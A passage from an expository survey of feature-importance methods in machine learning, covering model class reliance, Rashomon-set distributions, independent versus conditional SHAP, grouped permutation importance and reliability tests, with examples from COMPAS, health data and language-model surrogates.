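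| X1 or X2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| X2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |

If the perfect classifier is the reference, it is the only member of the set at any tolerance below 0.05, and the reliance on X1 is exactly 0.50. At a tolerance of 0.05, reliance ranges from 0.25 to 0.50, and at 0.10 it ranges from 0 to 0.50. The lower end reaches 0 when the tolerance equals the LOCO score of X1, because LOCO measures how much loss the analyst has to accept before a model without the feature qualifies. The conclusion about X1 therefore depends heavily on ε, and the data do not determine what ε should be.

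Most model classes are too large to list. To find the lowest reliance, Fisher and colleagues train models on a weighted mixture of real rows and rows with the feature swapped, and adjust the weights until the loss on the real rows reaches the limit. A model that does well on both kinds of row relies little on the feature. To find the highest reliance, they give the swapped rows a negative weight, so that training favours models that do badly on them. They can solve these problems for linear models and for some kernel-based models, which predict from a case's similarity to a set of reference points, but they left the problem open for neural networks.

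A simulated classifier illustrates the difference between retraining and model class reliance. Points of one class cluster around the origin, and points of the other scatter around a circle of radius 1. The classifier is a degree-3 polynomial in the two coordinates, trained on 300 points and tested on another 300. Both coordinates matter, because a point at the top of the circle has the same horizontal position as the cluster in the middle. Swapping the horizontal coordinate between points multiplied the reference model's loss by 3.47. The swap didn't change the loss of a model trained without that coordinate, because that model doesn't use it. Comparing the losses of these two models measures the training algorithm's reliance on the coordinate, not that of either model. Model class reliance instead covers every polynomial of this kind whose loss is at most about 10% above the reference model's.

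### Race and the COMPAS score

Fisher and colleagues developed this approach partly for models that nobody outside a company can inspect, such as COMPAS, a proprietary score of reoffending risk. According to *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020), the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS must depend on race or on proxies for it. Dong and Rudin object that another model might match the scores equally well without using race.

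Using criminal records from Broward County, Fisher and colleagues predicted each person's COMPAS score with a broad class of kernel models. Among the models that predicted the score relatively accurately, they computed the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex. They concluded from these ranges that race and sex probably don't dominate the score.

The conclusion holds only if one of these accurate models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. This assumption is weaker than the usual one, that the analyst knows the mathematical form of COMPAS and only has to estimate its coefficients. But an accurate fit to the published scores doesn't guarantee that the assumption is true. The bank classifier that refuses mismatched salaries makes the same decisions about real applicants as one that ignores the euro column, but only the first relies on that column. If COMPAS has a quirk like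 that and no accurate model in the class shares it, COMPAS's true reliance on race and sex can lie outside the range.

Reporting a separate range for each feature also hides how features substitute for each other. Dong and Rudin therefore record each good model's reliance on all features as a single point, and call the set of these points a variable importance cloud. In the table of four classifiers, the points for X1 and X2 run from (0.50, 0) through (0.25, 0.20) to (0, 0.40), so models that rely less on X1 rely more on X2.

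Dong and Rudin give a thought experiment about reoffending. Suppose that only past offending, detected or not, affects the risk, and that courts are more likely to convict people who are young or black. Good models could then rely mainly on race, on age or on criminal record. The cloud would show that race matters only in models that make little use of the other two. A court could use the cloud to choose a slightly less accurate model that doesn't rely on race, if the Rashomon set contains one.

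### When the range itself is unstable

The set of good models can change a great deal from one sample to the next. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* by drawing 500 samples, with replacement, from a data set of 124 rows. Between ten and more than ten thousand decision trees qualified as good, depending on the sample. In one sample, the good trees' reliance on a particular feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some of them did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them relied on it.

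Donnelly and colleagues replace the range with a distribution. For each new sample, they find all the good models and compute the share whose reliance on the feature is below a given value, then average these shares over the samples. With 738 samples, the average is within 0.05 of its long-run value with 95% confidence. This bound covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples, not the chance variation in the original data. In simulations with a known true model, though, the intervals they computed from one data set contained the true model's reliance about 95% of the time on new data sets. Every method they compared it with missed the true value almost every time for at least one feature.

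They applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors, using sparse decision trees to predict whether a cell contained a high level of HIV RNA. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked highest, with a 78.4% probability of having a reliance above zero. This figure is the average share of good trees that rely on the gene, not the probability that the gene affects HIV. It is still more informative than model class reliance, whose range for this gene included zero in 96.2% of the samples.

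Connecting the distribution to the true process requires a strong assumption that models with losses similar to those of the true process also rely on each feature to a similar degree. This assumption fails if X1 determines the label and X2 is an exact copy of X1, because a model that uses only X2 has the same loss as the true process but does not rely on X1. The method also requires a complete list or description of the good models, which in 2023 was available only for decision trees, linear models and their generalisations.

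### Average the predictions or the scores

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analyst with several good models and limited computing time gets better LOCO importance scores by averaging the models' predictions and scoring the combined model than by averaging the models' separate scores.

LOCO subtracts the losses of two separately trained models, and each of them falls short of the best possible model by a different amount. The difference between these shortfalls goes straight into the score. Averaging ten scores smooths out random variation but leaves the typical shortfall as it was, while averaging ten models' predictions makes the shortfall itself smaller. If B models' predictions have a correlation of ρ with each other, then with squared error

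error of the combined model's score ≈ error of the averaged scores × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B)

apart from a term that shrinks as the data set grows. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error by 45%. Models that make different mistakes benefit most.

The choice makes little difference to permutation and conditional scores. Both use the same model before and after the change, so the model's shortfall largely cancels out. Experiments by Paillard and colleagues confirmed this for conditional scores. For LOCO, the combined model gave more accurate scores on all three of their simulated problems.

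They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten models combined explained 62% of the variation, compared with an average of 54% individually. LOCO scores from the combined model picked out two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2. With averaged scores, the error bars for the additional proteins largely overlapped zero.

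This is good advice for a scientist who wants to learn about proteins, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to examine one particular model. The combined model's single score also hides how much the individual models disagree, which Donnelly and colleagues set out to measure.

### Explaining one language model with another

Researchers who can't inspect a company's language model often study an open one instead, much as Fisher and colleagues studied substitutes for COMPAS. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far findings from an open model apply to a closed one, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered true-or-false questions about short passages from the BoolQ data set. The researchers recorded each model's log-odds of "true", a measure of how strongly it favoured that answer. They then deleted one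 sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed.

The r² between two models measures their agreement as the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line function of the other's can explain. For the typical pair, r² was 0.72 for predictions but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Repeated measurements gave an r² of at least 0.91, so random variation in the models' responses explains little of the disagreement over sentences.

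The gap between predictions and sentences is partly an artefact of mixing the two answers. Any two competent models give higher log-odds to true statements than to false ones, and that alone makes their predictions agree. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also split the questions by the correct answer:

| Questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
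| Answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Within one answer, most of the gap disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. So it would be an exaggeration to say that the models give the same answers for different reasons. But an r² of about 0.5 is too low to assume that a sentence that matters to one model matters equally to another.

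An open model can sometimes predict which parts of a prompt matter most to another model. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was correct 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a count of shared words. In the remaining prompts, it was correct 47% of the time. Selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident of its answer did not improve accuracy.

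## Does a score describe the model or the data?

Two models that make the same predictions on real data can respond differently when an analyst deletes part of an input. Some researchers want an explanation to show that difference, while others want it to ignore any difference that never affects real data. The dispute is mostly about Shapley values and how to fill in the omitted features. Independent replacement draws the missing values independently of the ones the analyst keeps, while conditional replacement draws values that are consistent with them. Papers also call independent replacement "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold".

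### The case for independent replacement

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but approximated it with independent replacement, which is much easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent replacement is the correct definition. They treat a model as a causal system whose inputs cause its output. To find out what one input does, an experimenter sets it to a value and leaves the others alone. Typing a new salary into a loan application doesn't change the age on the form, so the ages should keep their usual distribution. Conditional replacement would draw ages typical of people with that salary, which would mix the effect of age into the salary's score.

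This argument doesn't require knowing how salary and age affect each other in real life. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the applicant's true features from the numbers entered into the model, and only the entered numbers cause the output.

In the two-feature example, X2 equals X1 in 90% of rows, and the classifier outputs X1. Suppose both features are 1 in the row to be explained. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to the difference, 0.5.

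| Features kept | Expected output, independent replacement | Expected output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when the analyst keeps X2 and replaces X1. With independent replacement, X1 adds 0.5 whether it comes before or after X2, and X2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for X1 and 0 for X2. With conditional replacement, X1 adds 0.5 if it comes first but only 0.1 after X2, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. X2 adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing after X1, so its Shapley value is 0.2. X2 therefore gets two fifths of the credit for the prediction, even though the classifier never uses it. If X2 were an exact copy of X1, as in an example that Janzing and colleagues use, each feature would get 0.25.

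This result is consistent with the requirement that Shapley values give zero to a feature that never changes the output, because the requirement applies to the expected outputs in the table, not to the classifier itself. In the conditional column, keeping X2 does change the expected output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the proof that Shapley values are unique can't justify any particular version of SHAP, because there are many ways to turn a model into a set of expected outputs, and each has its own unique Shapley values.

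In a fairness audit, conditional values could give a high score to an attribute that the model is forbidden to use and does not use, making the auditor think the model broke the rule. In one test, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, but conditional values gave the other seven non-zero scores as well.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional values can be very sensitive to small details of the data. The simplest way to estimate them is to average the model's output over the training rows that match the kept features. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the table, the only matching row is the patient's own. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, so averaging over all the orders in which features can be revealed gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Counting near matches helps, but it is unclear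 how near they should be. They propose taking all missing values from a single baseline input instead. This never gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use, but the analyst has to choose the baseline.

### The case for conditional replacement

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, hold that an explanation should not depend on inputs that never occur. Suppose again that X2 is an exact copy of X1, and compare the three classifiers from earlier that agree on every real row. Their Shapley values for the row in which both features are 1 are:

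| Classifier's output | Independent: X1, X2 | Conditional: X1, X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| X2 | 0, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Independent replacement gives three different explanations of the same decision because the classifiers classify mismatched rows differently. Conditional replacement gives the same explanation each time, but an auditor can't use it to determine which column a classifier uses. According to Frye and colleagues, conditional replacement measures how much the model depends on the information in a feature, rather than on the feature's place in the formula. A developer can also build a classifier so that perturbation-based explanations hide a feature the classifier uses.

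Frye and colleagues add that independent replacement is not a controlled test of the formula, because the model was not trained on the spliced inputs and its outputs on them may be erratic. Hase, Xie and Bansal's objection to scores that depend on the random seed supports the same side. So do Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management and argue, in Sarpong and Commey's summary, that evaluating a model where no data exist produces implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

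Frye and colleagues simulated 10,000 points with 20 features each to show that such explanations can be plainly wrong. In a normal point, the features are noisy readings of the same hidden coin flip, so all 20 are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are close to the opposite value. A forest trained to detect outliers found all of them. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Far fewer were wrong with conditional replacement.

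This happens because mixing features from different points creates rows with some values near 0 and others near 1, which the forest also correctly classifies as outliers. But conditional replacement had an advantage in this comparison, because the experimenters knew the exact distribution from which to draw the missing values.

Independent replacement can also give a useful feature a negative global score. In another simulation, the two features resemble disease severity and treatment intensity, and the label resembles death. Severe cases get more treatment, so treatment alone predicts death, even though it slightly lowers the risk at a given severity. A decision tree reproduced this pattern exactly. Frye and colleagues averaged the Shapley values for the probability of the true label, which should divide the model's accuracy among the features. Treatment's share was positive with conditional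 replacement but negative with independent replacement, as if treatment made the predictions worse, because independent replacement gave too much weight to rare combinations of severity and treatment.

In their last argument, Frye and colleagues consider a classifier that outputs the true probability of each class. If an analyst keeps some features and averages the output over the rest, weighting their values by how likely they are given the kept features, she gets the true probability of each class given the kept features alone. Conditional values then describe the data, because any other classifier that outputs the true probabilities would have the same ones. They checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and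 computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These agreed with the original forest's conditional values but not with its independent ones.

Conditional values are harder to estimate because the analyst needs a distribution for every subset of features she might keep. The statistical theory for them is also recent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for a global version. Existing software computes this version without any guarantee of coverage.

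### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right way to replace features depends on the purpose. They recommend replacing features independently to learn how a particular model behaves, and conditionally to learn about the world through the model.

Their example of being true to the model is a bank customer who wants to know how to get a loan. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. Then they set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the independent ranking.

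This result follows almost directly from the algebra. In a linear model, a feature's independent Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when the feature moves to the average. The test therefore confirms only that independent values predict the effect of editing a form.

To test which scores better describe the data, the researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others a coefficient of zero. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than independent values did, because they assigned some importance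 to correlated genes that the lasso had left out.

Changing the model also helped. An elastic net is a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features, and its independent values identified more of the true genes than the lasso's did. Tuning and fitting it took seconds, while computing the lasso's conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A scientist may therefore do better to choose a model that spreads weight across correlated features than to compute conditional values for one that doesn't.

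Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional values still gave BMI credit, because it correlates with the features the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi would call this a false alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out. Either reading can make sense, depending on which fairness criterion applies. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

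Some critics reject both options. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values don't match what people want from an explanation, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. User ratings don't settle the question either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to the SHAP variant that draws each missing feature separately, which creates the most unrealistic inputs.

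### What zero and non-zero scores imply

The same question arises for global scores. A scientist may want to conclude from a score that a biomarker is associated with a disease, or that it isn't. Ewald and colleagues worked out when such conclusions are valid. In the table, "optimal" means that no other model using the same features has a lower expected loss.

| Score | If it is not zero | Conditions | If it is zero | Conditions |
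|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | the feature predicts the label on its own | among cases with the same label, the feature is independent of the others | it doesn't predict the label on its own | the feature is independent of the others, both overall and among cases with the same label, and the model is optimal for log loss |
| Conditional | the feature adds information to the others | none | it adds nothing to the others | the model is optimal for log loss |
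| LOCO | the feature adds information to the others | both models are optimal, for log loss or squared error | it adds nothing to the others | both models are optimal for log loss |

These rules apply to exact scores. An analyst with a limited number of rows also has to rule out chance, and for conditional scores she needs an accurate sampler.

Permutation scores have the strictest conditions. In the two-feature example, X2 has a permutation score of 0 although it predicts the label with 90% accuracy. The rule for zero scores doesn't apply because X2 depends on X1. The reverse error can happen even when features are independent. In the exclusive-or example with two fair coins, each coin has a permutation score of 0.50 but predicts nothing on its own. The condition on cases with the same label fails here because one coin's result determines the other's once the label is known.

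A non-zero conditional score shows that a biomarker adds information about the disease beyond what the others provide, even if the model is poor. Suppose the biomarker added nothing. Then among patients whose other biomarkers are the same, its value would be unrelated to the disease, just as a freshly drawn value would be. Replacing the old value with the new one would leave the overall distribution of cases unchanged, so no model's expected loss would change and the score would be zero.

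The same reasoning doesn't work for LOCO, whose scores also reflect how well the training of each model went.

A zero score is harder to interpret because a model can ignore useful information. Even the best possible model can do this if the loss doesn't reward using the information. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a feature that affects only how widely an outcome varies, not its average. The best prediction under squared error ignores that feature, so the feature scores zero. Log loss rewards predicting the whole distribution correctly, which is why all the rules for zero scores require a model that is optimal under log loss. No real model is exactly optimal, so a zero score suggests, but doesn't prove, that a feature lacks useful information.

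No single score can show both whether a feature predicts the label on its own and whether it adds information to the other features, because the two answers can be opposite. The noisy copy of a biomarker described earlier predicts the label on its own but adds nothing to the other features, while the reverse is true of each of the two coins. A score that is non-zero exactly when a feature predicts the label on its own must therefore be zero for each coin, even though a score for added information must not be. We can also ask whether a feature adds information to only some of the others, such as three particular biomarkers, and the answer can depend on which ones we choose.

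The auditor's question, whether the model uses the feature, is different from all of these. A non-zero permutation or conditional score shows that it does, since a fixed model's loss can't change unless its output does. A LOCO score can't show this, because it depends on a second model, retrained without the feature.

Ewald and colleagues return to the data scientist with two conflicting rankings of what drives bicycle rentals. They tell her that features with high LOCO scores provide information about rentals that the other features don't, whereas features with high permutation scores may only share information with features that matter. This advice assumes that her forests are close to optimal. To check whether a feature predicts rentals on its own, she can train a model on that feature alone and compare it with a constant guess. In their simulation with five features, this method identified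 all three features that were associated with the target, while permutation missed one because the model relied on a near-copy of it. She could also test the association directly in the data, without a model.

### Why a SHAP value may not reveal the model's behaviour

Shapley values can mislead an analyst who only wants to understand the model, even when the analyst uses independent replacement and the features really are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which a feature that determines a prediction scores zero while an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

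It is easy to construct a case where a feature guarantees the output but scores 0. Suppose two features are independent fair coins. The model outputs 1 whenever the first is 1. When the first is 0, the model outputs 2 if the second is 1 and −2 if the second is 0. For the input where both are 1, the first feature alone guarantees the output. Revealing it first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while revealing it after the second feature lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1. These changes cancel when averaged, so the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

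*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. It concerns how the output would change if one feature moved a little, such as whether a higher salary would help an applicant. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP with independent replacement has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

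The simplest case is a model with one feature, such as a bank's model that uses only salary. Suppose it predicts a 60% chance of repayment for an applicant who earns $40,000 and 40% for the average applicant. Completeness requires salary's score to be 0.2. The score is the same whether the prediction rises or falls just above $40,000, so it doesn't show the applicant whether a slightly higher salary would help.

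The theorem extends this to many features under two assumptions:

- The feature can take values outside the small range that the user asks about, and some of the reference data lie there.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the range and any score, some model in the class has both. Suppose a user tries to tell from the score whether a model's output rises or falls. Let a be the lowest probability of recognising a rising model, over all such models, and b the lowest probability of recognising a falling one. The theorem states that

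a + b ≤ 1

A coin flip gives a = b = 0.5, which already reaches the limit. The same is true of deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still work for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For the simple models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, they prove that under mild conditions the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections and asked the same two questions about small changes to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. On tables, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because they examine the model close to the input.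 On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The theorem doesn't cover every perturbation method. Occlusion scores aren't complete, because they need not sum to any particular value. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated, as the score of 0.2 for X2, which the model doesn't use, illustrates. But when features are independent, conditional Shapley values equal the independent values and fail in the same way.

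### Narrower questions that have answers

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. If the question concerns only a tiny change in the input, the gradient is enough to answer it. For a linear model, SHAP is also enough.

For larger changes, the user can try many values of the feature if the output can't jump. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 when the feature changes by 1, and the user wants to detect any response of at least 0.01 to an increase of up to 0.05. A bump in the output that is 0.01 high must be at least 0.02 wide, or 40% of the range. A random query misses it with probability 0.6, and five queries all miss it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate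 that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

An analyst may also want to know whether she can safely discard a feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a small average SHAP value over the real rows isn't enough, because a model can depend on a feature whose independent SHAP value is zero on every one of them. They prove that the check becomes valid if the average covers every combination of the features' values, including combinations that never occur. To apply this, the analyst shuffles each column separately, computes SHAP values on the shuffled table and averages their absolute values for each feature. If a feature's average is small, she can safely discard it. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, even when its estimates of the Shapley values are poor.

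Impossible rows are useful here because they reveal dependence that doesn't show up in real rows. They also make the test err on the side of finding dependence. A classifier that rejects any row where the dollar and euro salaries don't match would fail the test for the euro column, even though that column never affects a real decision.

Knowing something about the model in advance also helps. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the possible models enough to make the remaining set less complex, as measured by how well that set can fit random labels. By this definition, the SHAP values for one application are informative to a customer who knows that the bank uses a shallow decision tree, but not to one who knows only that it uses some decision tree. The paper concludes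 that a developer who provides explanations should also disclose how simple or stable the model is.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. If X1 and X2 are interchangeable, some good models rely more on X1 and others more on X2, so a ranking that stays the same across models must contradict some of them or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Conditional replacement doesn't remove the problem when the features have equal causal effects.

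They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This suits a scientist who has no reason to prefer any one of the models. They also say that correlation makes SHAP audits for proxy discrimination unreliable. This is less of a problem for someone auditing one deployed classifier, who needs a faithful account of that classifier and doesn't care what retraining would produce.

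Correlation between features is a reason to score them together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can succeed.

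## Grouping features and testing whether a score can be trusted

An analyst scores correlated features together by shuffling their values as a block. If a shuffle gives a loan applicant someone else's dollar salary, it also gives them that person's euro salary, so the two entries still match. The resulting rise in loss is the group's permutation importance.

### Shuffling columns as a block

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, apply the same random reordering to every column in a group. This keeps the relationships within the group but breaks its links with the label and all other columns. They use the method to find which flight parameters predict long aircraft landings. Each parameter is a curve over time, which they convert into many numerical coefficients. A single coefficient means little to an airline, so they score all the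 coefficients of a curve together.

In the example with three classifiers that agree on every real row, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the label equals both. Shuffling X1 and X2 jointly gives all three classifiers the same importance score.

| Classifier's output | X1 shuffled alone | X2 shuffled alone | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

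After a joint shuffle, X1 and X2 still equal each other, so each classifier outputs their shared value, which matches the label half the time. The same happens with the two classifiers that use three copies of the label. Their single-feature scores add up to 0 for one classifier and 1.5 for the other, but the group score is 0.50 for both.

The classifiers differ only on mismatched rows, and a joint shuffle never creates any. The group score is therefore stable, but it can't show an auditor which column a classifier uses. If one column in the group is a protected attribute and the other is a legitimate criterion, the auditor still has to change them separately.

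The group score can't be worked out from the single scores either. Gregorutti and colleagues derive a formula for a model that matches the true relationship. For two features with linear effects, it is

group score = 2 × (β₁² × variance of x₁ + β₂² × variance of x₂ + 2β₁β₂ × covariance of x₁ and x₂)

The first two terms are the single scores, so their sum leaves out the last term. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each feature scores 2 whether the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise or x₁ − x₂ plus noise, but the pair scores 7.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The single scores add up to the group score when the features in the group are independent and their effects are additive.

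Joint shuffling also corrects two distortions described earlier. When ten copies of a column share its coefficient, their individual scores add up to only a tenth of the original score, but shuffling them together gives the full score. When a model outputs the difference between two identical features, the pair correctly scores 0.

Gregorutti and colleagues divide each group's score by its number of columns when comparing groups of different sizes, so the smaller of two equally important groups ranks higher. This suits an analyst who wants a short list of columns, but it is misleading for near-copies, because a group of ten copies of a useful column would again score a tenth of what the column scored alone.

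### Choosing the groups

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, distinguish between groups based on knowledge of the subject, such as all the measurements from one medical device, and groups that an algorithm finds in the data. One common algorithm, hierarchical clustering, starts with every column in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until no two are more similar than a cutoff the analyst chooses. In the breast tumour data, it would soon merge radius, perimeter and area.

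If the cutoff is too low, most columns end up in one group, whose score shows little more than how much better the model does than guessing. If it is too high, related columns stay in separate groups. Clustering by correlation also misses relationships like the one between the coordinates of points on a circle. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) adds that clusters can mix very different kinds of variables, which makes their scores hard to interpret. Groups based on subject knowledge avoid this, but they can work poorly if the important variables are spread across all of them.

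Shuffling a group can still create impossible rows if the group depends on columns outside it. For example, shuffling both salary columns together can assign a surgeon's pay to a student. Two groups can also dilute each other's scores, just as two columns can. Au and colleagues trained a support vector machine on simulated data with three groups of ten columns. The first two groups were near-copies of each other and carried a signal with a coefficient of 2, while the third carried an independent signal with a coefficient of 1.

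| Group | Joint shuffle | Retraining without the group | Training on the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

The last column shows how much the squared error falls compared with guessing the average. Retraining shows that the model can do without either one of the first two groups, but it doesn't show whether the model can do without both. By the formula above, shuffling both groups together should raise the error by about 8 in a model that matches the simulation, far more than the sum of their separate scores.

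Au and colleagues also added groups to a model one at a time, always choosing the most helpful one, and repeated this on 100 random splits of the data. The first group came first 46 times and the second 54 times. The third group always came next, and the remaining group improved the model enough to be worth adding in only 15 splits. This shows that the first two groups are interchangeable. Au and colleagues recommend joint shuffling when groups are nearly uncorrelated, because it takes little computation, and retraining when they are correlated.

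Correlation between groups can also make a useless group look useful. Chamma and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with ten groups of five columns, where only five groups affected the outcome. They trained neural networks and tested each group at a level that should give 5% false positives. With joint shuffling, the false positive rate rose above 5% when the groups were strongly correlated. They kept it at 5% by predicting each group from all the other columns and shuffling only the residuals, as a block. Both methods ranked the groups well, so the choice matters most to an analyst who wants to know whether a group has any effect.

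### Measuring how far the shuffled rows stray

An analyst with a large table may want to know whether the cheap permutation scores are good enough before she pays for conditional scores or retraining. Foote and Krizanc designed *TRIP*, short for "Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation", to answer this for random forests. It has five steps:

1. Add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the table and train the forest.
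2. Shuffle the column of interest. For each row, find the leaf that it reaches in every tree, and compute its average distance from the training rows in those leaves.
3. Compute the same distances after shuffling the random column instead.
4. For each row, subtract the second distance from the first, and average the differences.
5. Randomly swap the two distances within each row and average the differences again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than the real one.

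A large distance means the forest is predicting from training cases unlike the row. Even an ordinary row is some distance from the others in its leaf, so the test needs the random column for comparison.

Foote and Krizanc simulated tables of 500 rows and eight features. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave them p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the coordinates of points on a circle. With a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values was between about 0.3 and 0.75, and the permutation scores were hardly inflated. Foote and Krizanc advise against a fixed cutoff of 0.05, because a smaller distortion can still change the order of features with similar scores.

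They then trained a forest on 13 chemical measurements of 178 wines to tell three varieties apart. Proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol had the largest gaps between their permutation and conditional scores, and their p-values were much lower than those of ash and malic acid, whose gaps were small.

In all these examples, Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the true importance and anything above it in the permutation score as inflation. But the two scores differ even when a model extrapolates perfectly. In a linear model that matches their first simulation, each of the two correlated features would have a permutation score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.875. By their standard, more than half of the permutation score would be inflation, although the model predicts the shuffled rows correctly.

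A low p-value also doesn't prove that a score is wrong. Suppose a forest splits only on X1, and X2 is closely correlated with X1. Shuffling X2 leaves each row in its original leaf but moves it away from the other rows there, so the p-value is low. The forest's predictions don't change, so X2 correctly scores 0.

The test stops working when there are many features, because all the distances between rows become similar. Foote and Krizanc ran simulations with up to 250 features and 150 rows, and the p-values of dependent features rose as they added features, whichever distance measure they used. They suggest first combining the features into a few components, each a weighted sum of a small number of features. For a prostate cancer data set, they reduced 630 genes to seven components. The three with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between permutation and conditional scores, but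 this is weak evidence because there were only 34 test patients. The forest trained on the components is also a different model from one trained on the genes. The test uses leaves, so it doesn't apply to neural networks or other models without trees.

### Noise from shuffles, rows and training

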